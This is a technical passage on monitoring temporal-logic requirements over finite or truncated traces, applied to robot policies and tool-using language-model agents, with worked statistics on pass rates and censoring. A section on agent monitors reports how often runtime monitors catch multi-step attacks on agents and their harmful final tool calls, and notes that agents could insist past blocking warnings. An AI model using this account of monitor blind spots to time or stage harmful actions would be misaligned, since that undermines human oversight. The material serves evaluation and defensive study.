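To compute it, the monitor gives each recorded state its exact margin and each missing state the full range of margins that are physically possible. It then applies the ordinary rules to both ends. Clearance can't be negative, so the margin of an unrecorded state is at least −0.3 metres, and it may be very large. For G[0,7] safe, the intervals develop as follows:

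| After state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end (m) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **0.1** |
| Upper end (m) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The upper end of the interval is the lowest margin so far, since later states can't raise a minimum. At state 7 no states are missing, so the interval shrinks to a single number. For the unbounded G safe, the interval at state 7 is still −0.3 to 0.1 metres, and the lower end stays at −0.3 however long the robot drives safely.

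If the upper end of the robustness interval is negative, every continuation violates the formula, and if the lower end is positive, every continuation satisfies it. If the interval contains zero, the verdict is still open. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the corresponding qualitative monitor, which returns true, false or unknown. The interval only bounds the final robustness, so estimating where it is likely to fall requires a prediction, such as one with a conformal correction.

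For some formulas, the calculated interval is wider than the one defined by the possible continuations, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that the two are the same. The difference arises because the rules treat two appearances of the same unknown value as if they were independent. Suppose one requirement sets a clearance of at least 0.5 metres at state 8, and another, meant to keep the robot near a wall, sets a clearance of at most 0.4 metres at the same state. No value satisfies both. The best compromise is 0.45 metres, which misses each by 0.05, so the true upper end is −0.05 from the start. The calculation combines the best case for each requirement separately and gives an upper end of +0.4, so the conflict doesn't show until state 8. Its conclusive verdicts are still correct, but they can come late, as they did with the truth tables for LTL3.

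The same paper gives constant-memory methods for monitoring some unbounded formulas. For G safe, the monitor keeps the lowest margin so far. As printed, these methods take minimums and maximums over recorded samples only, so for G safe on the robot's log they give 0.1 metres, which is only the upper end of the interval. For G F φ they give the margin of φ at the last sample, which is what the formula reduces to on a completed trace. On an unfinished run, the monitor must combine these numbers with the range of margins possible at the missing states.

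In experiments with car models and with an automatic grader for an online course, Deshmukh and colleagues ended each simulation as soon as the interval determined the verdict. The simulations typically took several hours, and stopping early saved 10% to 20% of that time in most of the experiments. The monitor added less than 1%. The method is still in use, and *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the interval to a larger logic.

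A simpler kind of online monitor waits until the horizon has passed. The RTAMT library rewrites a formula about the future as one about the past. "Low battery implies F[0,4] dock" becomes "if the battery was low four seconds ago, the robot has been at its dock at some time since then". The monitor's output at state t is the robustness for state t − 4, so the first four outputs correspond to no state and should be discarded. This monitor always takes the full four seconds, even if the robot docks one second after the warning.

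### When software shortens the window

If a log ends before a formula's horizon, many programs that evaluate stored logs shorten the window to the part the log covers. This applies the neutral view, often without notifying the user.

The RTAMT documentation describes this behaviour, defining the value of a bounded operator over the part of its window that overlaps the trace. (For future operators, the printed formula intersects the window with only the states up to t, which would exclude the future altogether. The definition by Yamaguchi and colleagues uses the whole recorded trace.) Unbounded operators run to the last sample.

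A trace of three states is enough to change the verdict. The requirement is G[0,3] safe, and the recorder stops one state early:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the window shortened to states 0 to 2, the robustness is +0.1 and the robot passes. Over the full window, it is −0.1, so the robot fails. The recorded states alone show only that the robustness is between −0.3 and +0.1, which is not enough to decide whether the robot passes.

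For "eventually", shortening the window can cause the opposite error, a violation reported too early. On the delivery robot's original log, the shortened window of F[0,4] dock at state 5 contains only states 5, 6 and 7. The robot isn't at its dock in any of them, so the program reports a violation of G[0,7] (low battery implies F[0,4] dock), although the robot still has two seconds left to reach the dock.

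If the whole window lies beyond the end of the log, "always" has a robustness of +∞ and "eventually" has a robustness of −∞, according to RTAMT's documentation. On the eight-state log, G[8,20] safe would therefore get the best possible score without any relevant measurements. One such value is also enough to make the average robustness over many episodes infinite.

*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a library for evaluating STL on graphics processors, fills the missing part of the window with a value that the user chooses. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues suggest repeating the last value or using a large negative number. For F[1,3] φ at the last recorded state, the whole window is filled this way, so the user's choice determines the result. If φ has a positive margin in the last state, the formula passes when the last value is repeated and fails when a large negative number is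 used.

Simulink Test, a commercial testing tool, reports such cases as "untested". According to MathWorks' *Assess Temporal Logic by Using Temporal Assessments*, a check that requires a response after a trigger gets this result if too little simulation time remains after the trigger. With the Extend Results option, the check is untested only if the response hasn't arrived by the end of the simulation. A check whose trigger never occurs is also untested, so it doesn't count as a pass. In MathWorks' *Why are my temporal assessments returning "untested"*, a user asks about a test whose trigger came at 8 seconds and opened a ten-second window, but whose simulation stopped at 15 seconds. The suggested fix is to run the simulation longer or make the trigger come earlier.

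If a tool shortens windows, an engineer can compare the formula's horizon with the number of the last recorded state before evaluating it. If the log is too short, the interval calculation still gives a sound result. A rougher check is to evaluate the formula twice, first with zero-clearance states appended to the log and then with states of very large clearance in their place. If the verdict changes, the recorded states don't determine whether the formula holds.

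### Violations between two samples

The verdict "true" for G[0,7] safe covers eight moments. The robot kept moving during the seven seconds between them, but the log doesn't record its clearance then. Some monitors work with continuous time, but they lack this data too. Deshmukh and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues, and MathWorks describe monitors that hold each sampled value constant until the next sample. Such a monitor cannot detect a violation that begins and ends between two samples.

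A limit on speed makes it possible to say more. Suppose the clearance can change by at most L metres per second, and two neighbouring samples, Δ seconds apart, show clearances d1 and d2. At a time s after the first sample, the clearance is at least d1 − L s, because it can't have fallen faster. It is also at least d2 − L (Δ − s), because it can't recover faster before the second sample. The first bound falls with s and the second rises, so the lowest clearance that both allow is where they meet:

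`lowest possible clearance = (d1 + d2 - L Δ) / 2`

States 3 and 4 of the robot's log have clearances of 0.5 and 0.4 metres, one second apart. If L is 1 metre per second, the formula gives (0.9 − 1)/2 = −0.05 metres. The robot could have touched an obstacle and backed away again without leaving a trace in the log. Samples of 0.42 and 0.40 metres taken 0.2 seconds apart guarantee (0.82 − 0.2)/2 = 0.31 metres, which is above the threshold. For the whole log, with L still at 1 metre per second and negative results replaced by zero:

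| Between states | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible clearance (m) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Only three of the seven gaps are certain to be safe. The log would be enough to prove safety throughout if clearance could change by no more than 0.3 metres per second. Clearance changed at that rate between states 0 and 1, so this limit would allow nothing faster than a change already in the log.

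L has to include the speed of obstacles as well as the robot's. If the robot drives at up to 0.5 metres per second and people walk towards it at up to 1.5, L is 2. The bound fails if an obstacle appears without approaching, for example when a door swings open or the sensor misses a glass panel. If two neighbouring samples differ by more than L Δ, either L is too small or a reading is wrong.

An engineer who wants to keep an ordinary monitor can raise the threshold instead. If every sample is at least 0.3 + L Δ/2 metres, the formula guarantees that the value stays at or above 0.3 metres between samples. With L at 1 metre per second, the threshold is 0.8 metres at one sample per second and 0.4 metres at five. With a slow recorder, the monitor therefore rejects many episodes that were safe.

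Sampling affects "eventually" in the opposite way. A robot may pass through its delivery zone between two samples, and the monitor then reports that the robot never arrived. If the robot must stop there and hand over a parcel, "goal" should require a stay longer than the time between samples, so that at least one sample is taken during the stay.

Irregular timestamps can also stretch a deadline. A monitor that counts samples treats a four-second deadline as four steps if it expects one sample per second. RTAMT expects this rate by default and tolerates deviations of 10%, so the four steps can take up to 4.4 seconds without raising a warning. Larger deviations increase a counter that the user can read. For example, with samples at 0, 1.02 and 2.14 seconds, the counter shows one violation because the last gap was 1.12 seconds. The library also rejects deadlines that aren't whole multiples of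 the sampling period.

### Training policies on these formulas

Robustness is a number, so it can serve as a reward, and some researchers train policies to maximise it. But it depends on the whole trajectory, which makes training harder. To "visit A, then B", a policy needs a record of whether it has already visited A, as well as its current position. Early methods also gave the policy a score only at the end of the episode.

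*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) uses trajectories of a fixed length, x_0 to x_T. The method first assigns times to the goals. For "reach A within 160 steps and reach B within 160 steps", it might assign step 35 to A and step 120 to B. A policy then learns to meet this schedule. Its input includes the time index, the number of goals reached so far and a record of any broken safety constraint. The policy gets rewards along the way, but the robustness of the whole trajectory enters the reward only at the last step. Across five simulated environments, the method improved the task success rate by 31.6% on average over the best competing method.

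The end of an episode is then part of the task. If the formula's horizon is at most T, the trajectory is long enough to evaluate it, and the policy can use the time index to determine how long it has left, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks with a real time limit. The drawback is that the formula does not penalise a policy for reaching step T at full speed, half a metre from a wall, much as their simulated robot threw itself forward in the last moments. Making "always" last longer than "eventually" helps, for example by requiring safety until step 200 for a delivery due by step 160.

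Meng and colleagues leave out formulas that contain "or" and formulas with an "eventually" inside an "always". Their method therefore excludes G[0,7] (low battery implies F[0,4] dock) for both reasons, since "A implies B" means "not A, or B". They note that extra variables could represent such formulas, including a separate time for each moment that the "always" covers.

In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) define satisfaction over infinite runs and allow infinite time bounds. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock. The policy's input includes the automaton's current locations and clock readings, which can show, for example, that a warning came three seconds ago. The reward comes from the automaton's acceptance condition, which requires accepting locations to recur infinitely often. They prove that a policy with the maximum total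 reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In several simulated experiments, their policies satisfied long formulas more often than policies trained on robustness. Under this definition of satisfaction, a time limit during training truncates the run unless the formula has already been decided, so the learning algorithm should keep its estimate of later rewards at a timeout.

They use robustness only to evaluate the finished policy, because a policy can have higher average robustness and still violate the requirement more often. Suppose one policy achieves a margin of +1 metre in half its runs and −0.1 metres in the other half, while another always achieves +0.1 metres. The first has the higher average, 0.45 metres against 0.1, but violates the requirement half the time. Their definition of robustness should be checked before reuse, because as printed it takes the larger margin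 for "and" instead of the smaller one, which would pass "safe and at the goal" when only one of the two is true.

Training code can also compute a different number from the monitor's. Neural networks learn more easily from smooth functions, so Kapoor and colleagues describe replacements for the minimum and maximum. One replacement for the maximum of N margins is

`(1/τ) log(exp(τ m_1) + ... + exp(τ m_N))`

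where a larger τ gives a closer approximation. Suppose a robot misses its goal by 0.1 metres in each of eight states. The true robustness of "eventually goal" is −0.1. With τ = 10, the smooth version gives about +0.11, so the training score is positive for a robot that never arrived. The verdict on a trained policy should therefore come from the exact minimum and maximum.

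## From single-episode verdicts to a claim about the controller

A verdict covers one run, but anyone who has to approve a controller needs to judge runs that haven't happened yet. The usual method is to test the policy in many episodes and report the fraction that satisfy the formula. This pass rate estimates the chance that another episode of the same length, under the same conditions, would satisfy it. The conditions include the maps, starting positions, people in the corridor and version of the policy.

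### What 300 episodes without a violation establish

Suppose the delivery robot drives 300 independent episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the monitor for G safe finds no violation. The pass rate is 100%, but the risk needn't be zero. Let p be the chance that an episode contains a violation. The chance that all 300 episodes are free of violations is (1 − p)^300, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

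`(1 - p)^300 = 0.05`

`p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1.0%`

If the true risk were higher than 1.0%, the chance of a result this good would have been less than 5%. This is a probability of the test result, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 1.0%.

For n episodes without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 such episodes. A single violation among the 300 episodes would raise their bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

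Most robot tests are much smaller. *Logic-VLA* (2026), which trains a drone policy to follow STL formulas, measures satisfaction over 10 simulated flights for each combination of task, formula and environment. Ten flights without a violation give an upper bound of 26% on the violation rate for that combination. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical. None of the 13 reported confidence intervals. He calculates that estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials.

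The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. If the 300 episodes use 30 starting positions ten times each, and both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, there are only 30 different episodes and the bound is 9.5%. Errors in the monitor also weaken the bound. A monitor that detects only 80% of the episodes with a violation could miss some among the 300, so if it reports none, the bound is about 1.2%.

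### How the risk grows with length

The 1.0% bound applies to 1,000 steps under the tested conditions, and adding more episodes of that length never turns it into a claim about "always". Suppose that every step carries the same small risk q, independently of the others. The chance of no violation in n steps is then (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.00001 and one step per second:

| Steps | Duration | Chance of no violation |
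|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 99% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 90% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 0.005% |

The chance tends to zero as n grows for any q > 0, so on an infinite run this controller violates G safe with probability 1.

The 300 episodes contain 300,000 steps. With q = 0.00001, the chance that all of them are safe is about 5%, so the test can only just rule out this level of risk. A controller with a slightly lower risk could pass the test and yet violate the requirement in more than half of 28-hour runs.

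Real risks vary from step to step. If q_t is the risk at step t, given no violation so far, the chance of no violation is the product of the terms 1 − q_t. On an infinite run, this product stays above zero exactly when no q_t equals 1 and the sum of the q_t is finite. A robot that parks for good behind a locked door could meet these conditions. The risk can also rise later in a run. If the battery never runs low before step 2,000, episodes of 1,000 steps contain no evidence about how the robot drives on a low battery.

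Estimating the risk at each step avoids assuming that it is constant. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language-model agents whose episodes end when they make a certain claim. Its statistical model has a separate baseline for each step.

### Counting episodes that stopped early

Suppose an engineer plans 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, but a time limit cuts off 40 of them at step 200, with no violation up to that point. Of the other 60, six violate G safe at step 600 and 54 reach step 1,000 safely.

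Counting the 40 short episodes as passes gives a violation rate of 6%, but nobody knows what would have happened in their remaining 800 steps. Statisticians call these episodes right-censored, because the log shows only that any violation would have come after step 200.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each episode for as long as its log lasts. For every step j with at least one violation, let n_j be the number of episodes still under observation just before it, and d_j the number that violate the formula there for the first time. Then:

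`estimated chance of no violation up to step t = product of (1 - d_j / n_j) over all such steps j up to t`

Here the only such step is 600, where 60 episodes are still running and 6 violate the formula. The estimate is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9, so the estimated risk of a violation by step 1,000 is 10%. *OSCAR* (2026) uses the same estimator to learn how long various obstacles block a robot's path. If the robot takes another route before the obstacle moves, the case counts as "still blocked" until then and is excluded from the calculation afterward.

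Leaving out the 40 short episodes would also give 10%, but only because no violation occurred before step 200. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 episodes violate the formula at step 100, the time limit ends 40 of the other 90 at step 200, and 5 of the remaining 50 violate it at step 600. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of no violation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the risk is 19%. Counting the short episodes as passes gives 15%. Leaving them out gives 25%, because it discards 40 episodes that passed step 100 without a violation.

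Censoring also makes the estimate less certain. In the original example, the risk after step 200 is estimated from 60 episodes, and the exact 95% upper bound for 6 violations in 60 is about 19%. If there had been no violations at all, the bound for 1,000 steps would be 4.9%, compared with 3.0% if all 100 episodes had run to full length.

### When the reason for stopping is related to the risk

Kaplan-Meier estimation assumes independent censoring, which means that at every step, the episodes that stop there would have had the same future risk as those that continue. This holds if the engineer assigned the episode lengths at random beforehand. It also holds in the study of language-model agents, because that study stops every remaining episode at step 20. The assumption fails if the 40 short episodes all took place in a crowded ward that slowed down the simulator.

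Human takeovers usually break the assumption because people intervene when a collision looks likely. Suppose an operator ended the 40 short episodes, and 20 of them would otherwise have led to a violation by step 1,000. Without the takeovers, 26% of the 100 episodes would have contained a violation, but the estimate is still 10%. The logs don't record how many collisions the operator prevented. Without any assumption about them, the true percentage could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 40 episodes would have led to a violation, to 46%, if all of them would have. A report should give this range or count "violation or takeover" as the event, which occurred in 46 episodes.

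A safety filter can bias the estimate even more. The policy's own trace ends at the first action the filter replaces, which is where a violation was most likely. If the filter catches every dangerous action in time, the policy's traces contain no violations and the estimated risk is zero, even if the policy would crash every day without the filter. The first replaced action is then a better event to count. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a filter that checks each tool call a language model proposes before the call runs, so the filter's rejections can be logged directly.

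Some policies can end an episode themselves, for example by parking and calling for help. If a robot parks whenever a corridor gets busy, only the episodes in quiet corridors continue. The estimate is then valid only if the robot would have been just as safe in the busy ones.

An episode that ends because the job is done needs different treatment. Suppose 90 of 100 robots deliver their parcel safely at step 100 and switch themselves off, while 5 of the other 10 violate G safe at step 300. If the requirement is "keep clear of obstacles on this job", the 90 traces are complete and the violation rate is 5%. Treating them as censored would give 50%, which estimates how often violations would occur if no robot could finish before step 300.

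### The same error for "eventually"

For F goal, the event is the first arrival, and the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose a time limit again cuts 40 of 100 episodes at step 200, before the robot arrives. In the other 60 episodes, 10 robots break a wheel at step 400, 45 arrive at step 600 and 5 are still driving at step 1,000. Counting every episode without an arrival as a failure gives a success rate of 45%, which is too low because many of the 40 might have arrived later.

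The broken robots will never arrive, so they must stay in the calculation as robots that haven't arrived. This makes the Kaplan-Meier estimate 45/60, or 75%. Censoring them at step 400 would give 45/50, or 90%, because censoring assumes that a robot with a broken wheel is as likely to arrive as any other. The 75% is the estimated chance of arriving by step 1,000. The eventual success rate also depends on whether the 5 robots that are still driving arrive later.

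Arkhangelskiy makes this distinction in tests on a real robot arm that moves objects from one bin to another. The analysis covers about 995 episodes. A person steered the arm in 396 of them, and four neural policies controlled it in the rest. The analysis censors attempts that run out of time, but counts safety stops and objects lost outside the workspace as attempts that would never succeed. The choice matters most for the policy SmolVLA, which would have looked better than it was if its safety stops had been censored. These stops ended 18.6% of its episodes, compared with 2.0% to 4.2% for the other three policies.

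### Monitors on robot policies

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies LTLf monitors to seven neural policies for robot arms, on 50 simulated kitchen tasks and 40 tabletop tasks. It finds that a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean safer execution, and that successful episodes can contain violations.

The paper's main safety measure divides the number of violations by the number of times a requirement applied. A policy that never picks anything up therefore earns no credit for never dropping anything. After a violation, the monitor resets once the robot has recovered, so it can count several violations in one episode.

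Under LTLf, "eventually" must come true before the trace ends, and this affects the rule for a stable grasp, G (grasped implies (stable U released)). If a time limit stops the episode while the robot is holding a cup steadily, the rule is false, because "until" requires the release to happen. Using weak "until" would pass this episode and still catch every unstable grasp. Anyone who uses the published rates should check how grasps still in progress at the end of an episode were counted.

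"Always" requirements are easier to interpret. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) writes its safety requirements as STL invariants and checks recorded episodes for 27 combinations of policy and benchmark. Fifteen tabletop policies had success rates above 90%, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes broke at least one safety rule. A recorded violation of an invariant is conclusive, so longer episodes could have raised these figures but not lowered them.

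All the published requirements in *MANIGUARD* are safety properties too. Its monitor never intervenes, and the simulation continues after a violation, so we can still observe whether the robot completes its task. We couldn't do this in a simulator that stops at the first collision.

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) avoids undecided verdicts by using operators that look backwards. Its G[0,1s] means "throughout the last second", so the monitor can evaluate it at every step from states it already has. The difficulty comes at the start of an episode, when less than a second of data exists. The paper defines the window there as only the steps recorded so far, so the first verdict is based on a single state.

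A backward-looking verdict still doesn't cover what happens next. One of their case studies looks for unstable successes, runs that count as successes but could still become failures. F goal is true of such a run, so a user who wants the object to stay in place needs a formula such as F G[0,1s] goal, which uses forward-looking operators.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their labels directly from camera images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a proposition is true if this list is close enough to that of a reference image. They compared the results with the true states on 100 simulated drives and several robot-arm tasks. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was between 0.80 and 0.85 for the drives (1 is perfect) and averaged 0.81 on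 recordings of real robot arms. These scores are better evidence about the monitor than about learned controllers, because a conventional feedback controller produced the drives and the real-arm recordings were demonstrations.

This monitor applies the neutral view after every step, so for "eventually reach A" it keeps raising alerts until the robot arrives. Counting these alerts as violations would give even a perfect policy a poor score.

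*SENTINEL* (2025) combines sampled runs of household agents into a tree and checks formulas that can refer to all of its branches or to at least one. It uses only formulas that make sense on finite trees, and leaves out deadlines because current simulators lack accurate timing. "Safe on all branches" means safe on all sampled branches, so the bound for episodes without a violation still applies.

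### Monitors on language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as sending an email or transferring money, and its trace is the sequence of these calls. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) test seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. They score each run by the weighted share of its rules that it satisfies. This differs from a pass rate because a run that scores 0.9 has still broken at least one rule.

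The logic uses the strong "next", and "always" is true past the end of the trace. While the agent is running, the monitor checks only rules that a finite trace can refute, and it leaves "eventually" until the run is over. A typical rule is "every search is eventually followed by a citation". A run can also end because the agent has used up its budget of 20 to 60 calls, depending on the difficulty. If the scorer treats such a run as complete, it counts a search just before the cut-off as a violation.

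Reusing these definitions can also give wrong results, because the basic proposition "the agent called tool t" refers to the whole trace and so has the same value at every position. With this proposition, "every search is eventually followed by a citation" is true even if the only citation came before the search. The benchmark avoids this problem by checking order with separate propositions such as "a comes before b".

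The three settings show how an intervention changes what the score measures. In the first, the monitor only scores the finished run. In the second, it blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets the agent insist, which raised the average score for five of the seven models. In the third, it ends the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models scored lowest in this setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.60 without intervention, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced endings. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low scores to agents losing the chance to recover. The forced endings are also dependent censoring, because they stop only runs with repeated violations.

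*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded runs from security benchmarks through an existing monitor. Its rules check what happened before a call, for example "before any deletion, someone must have approved it". Each call gets a final verdict as soon as it appears, so cutting the log short can hide later violations but can't leave an earlier call undecided.

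In the STAC benchmark, each of 483 recorded attacks builds up to a harmful last call. The monitor flagged this call in 347 attacks (71.8%), but it raised an alarm before the last call in only 57. If the logs had stopped one call earlier, the detection rate would have been 11.8%.

In another benchmark, AgentDojo, the monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on one model, GPT-4o. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%, with a 95% interval from 22.0% to 37.8%. The main reason is that each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets the chance to approve anything. The rule "no deletion without approval" then becomes "no deletion", and the monitor flags any run with a risky type of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts.

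They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the approval and the state before and after. None of the benchmarks they monitored records real timestamps, so nobody can check deadlines on them. The twelve fields don't include why a run ended, which is also needed to tell complete traces from truncated ones.

### What a report should contain

A reader can recalculate a pass rate, or reject it, only if the report gives the details behind it. For the first 100 episodes with 40 early cut-offs, they could look like this:

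| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Formula | G safe, where "safe" means a clearance of at least 0.3 metres |
| Semantics | LTL3, with every time limit treated as a truncation |
| Sampling rate | One state per second, with no check between samples |
| Episode lengths | 40 episodes of 200 steps, 6 of 600 and 54 of 1,000 |
| Reasons for ending | 40 short time limits, assigned at random beforehand; 6 stops by the simulator at a violation; 54 full time limits |
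| Interventions | No takeovers and no safety filter |
| Verdicts on G safe | 0 true, 6 false, 94 inconclusive |
| Verdicts on G[0,1000] safe | 54 true, 6 false, 40 inconclusive |
| Estimated risk by step 1,000 | 10% (Kaplan-Meier), with a 95% upper bound of 19% |
| Test conditions | Version of the policy, maps, starting positions, number of people in the corridors |

The two rows of verdicts come from the same logs. The bounded formula's row shows how many episodes lasted long enough to provide evidence about 1,000 steps, while the unbounded formula's row can never have an entry under "true". For a requirement that applies only after a trigger, such as G (low battery implies F[0,600] dock), the report should also give the number of low-battery warnings. If there were none, even a 100% pass rate is no evidence about whether the robot returns to its dock in time.
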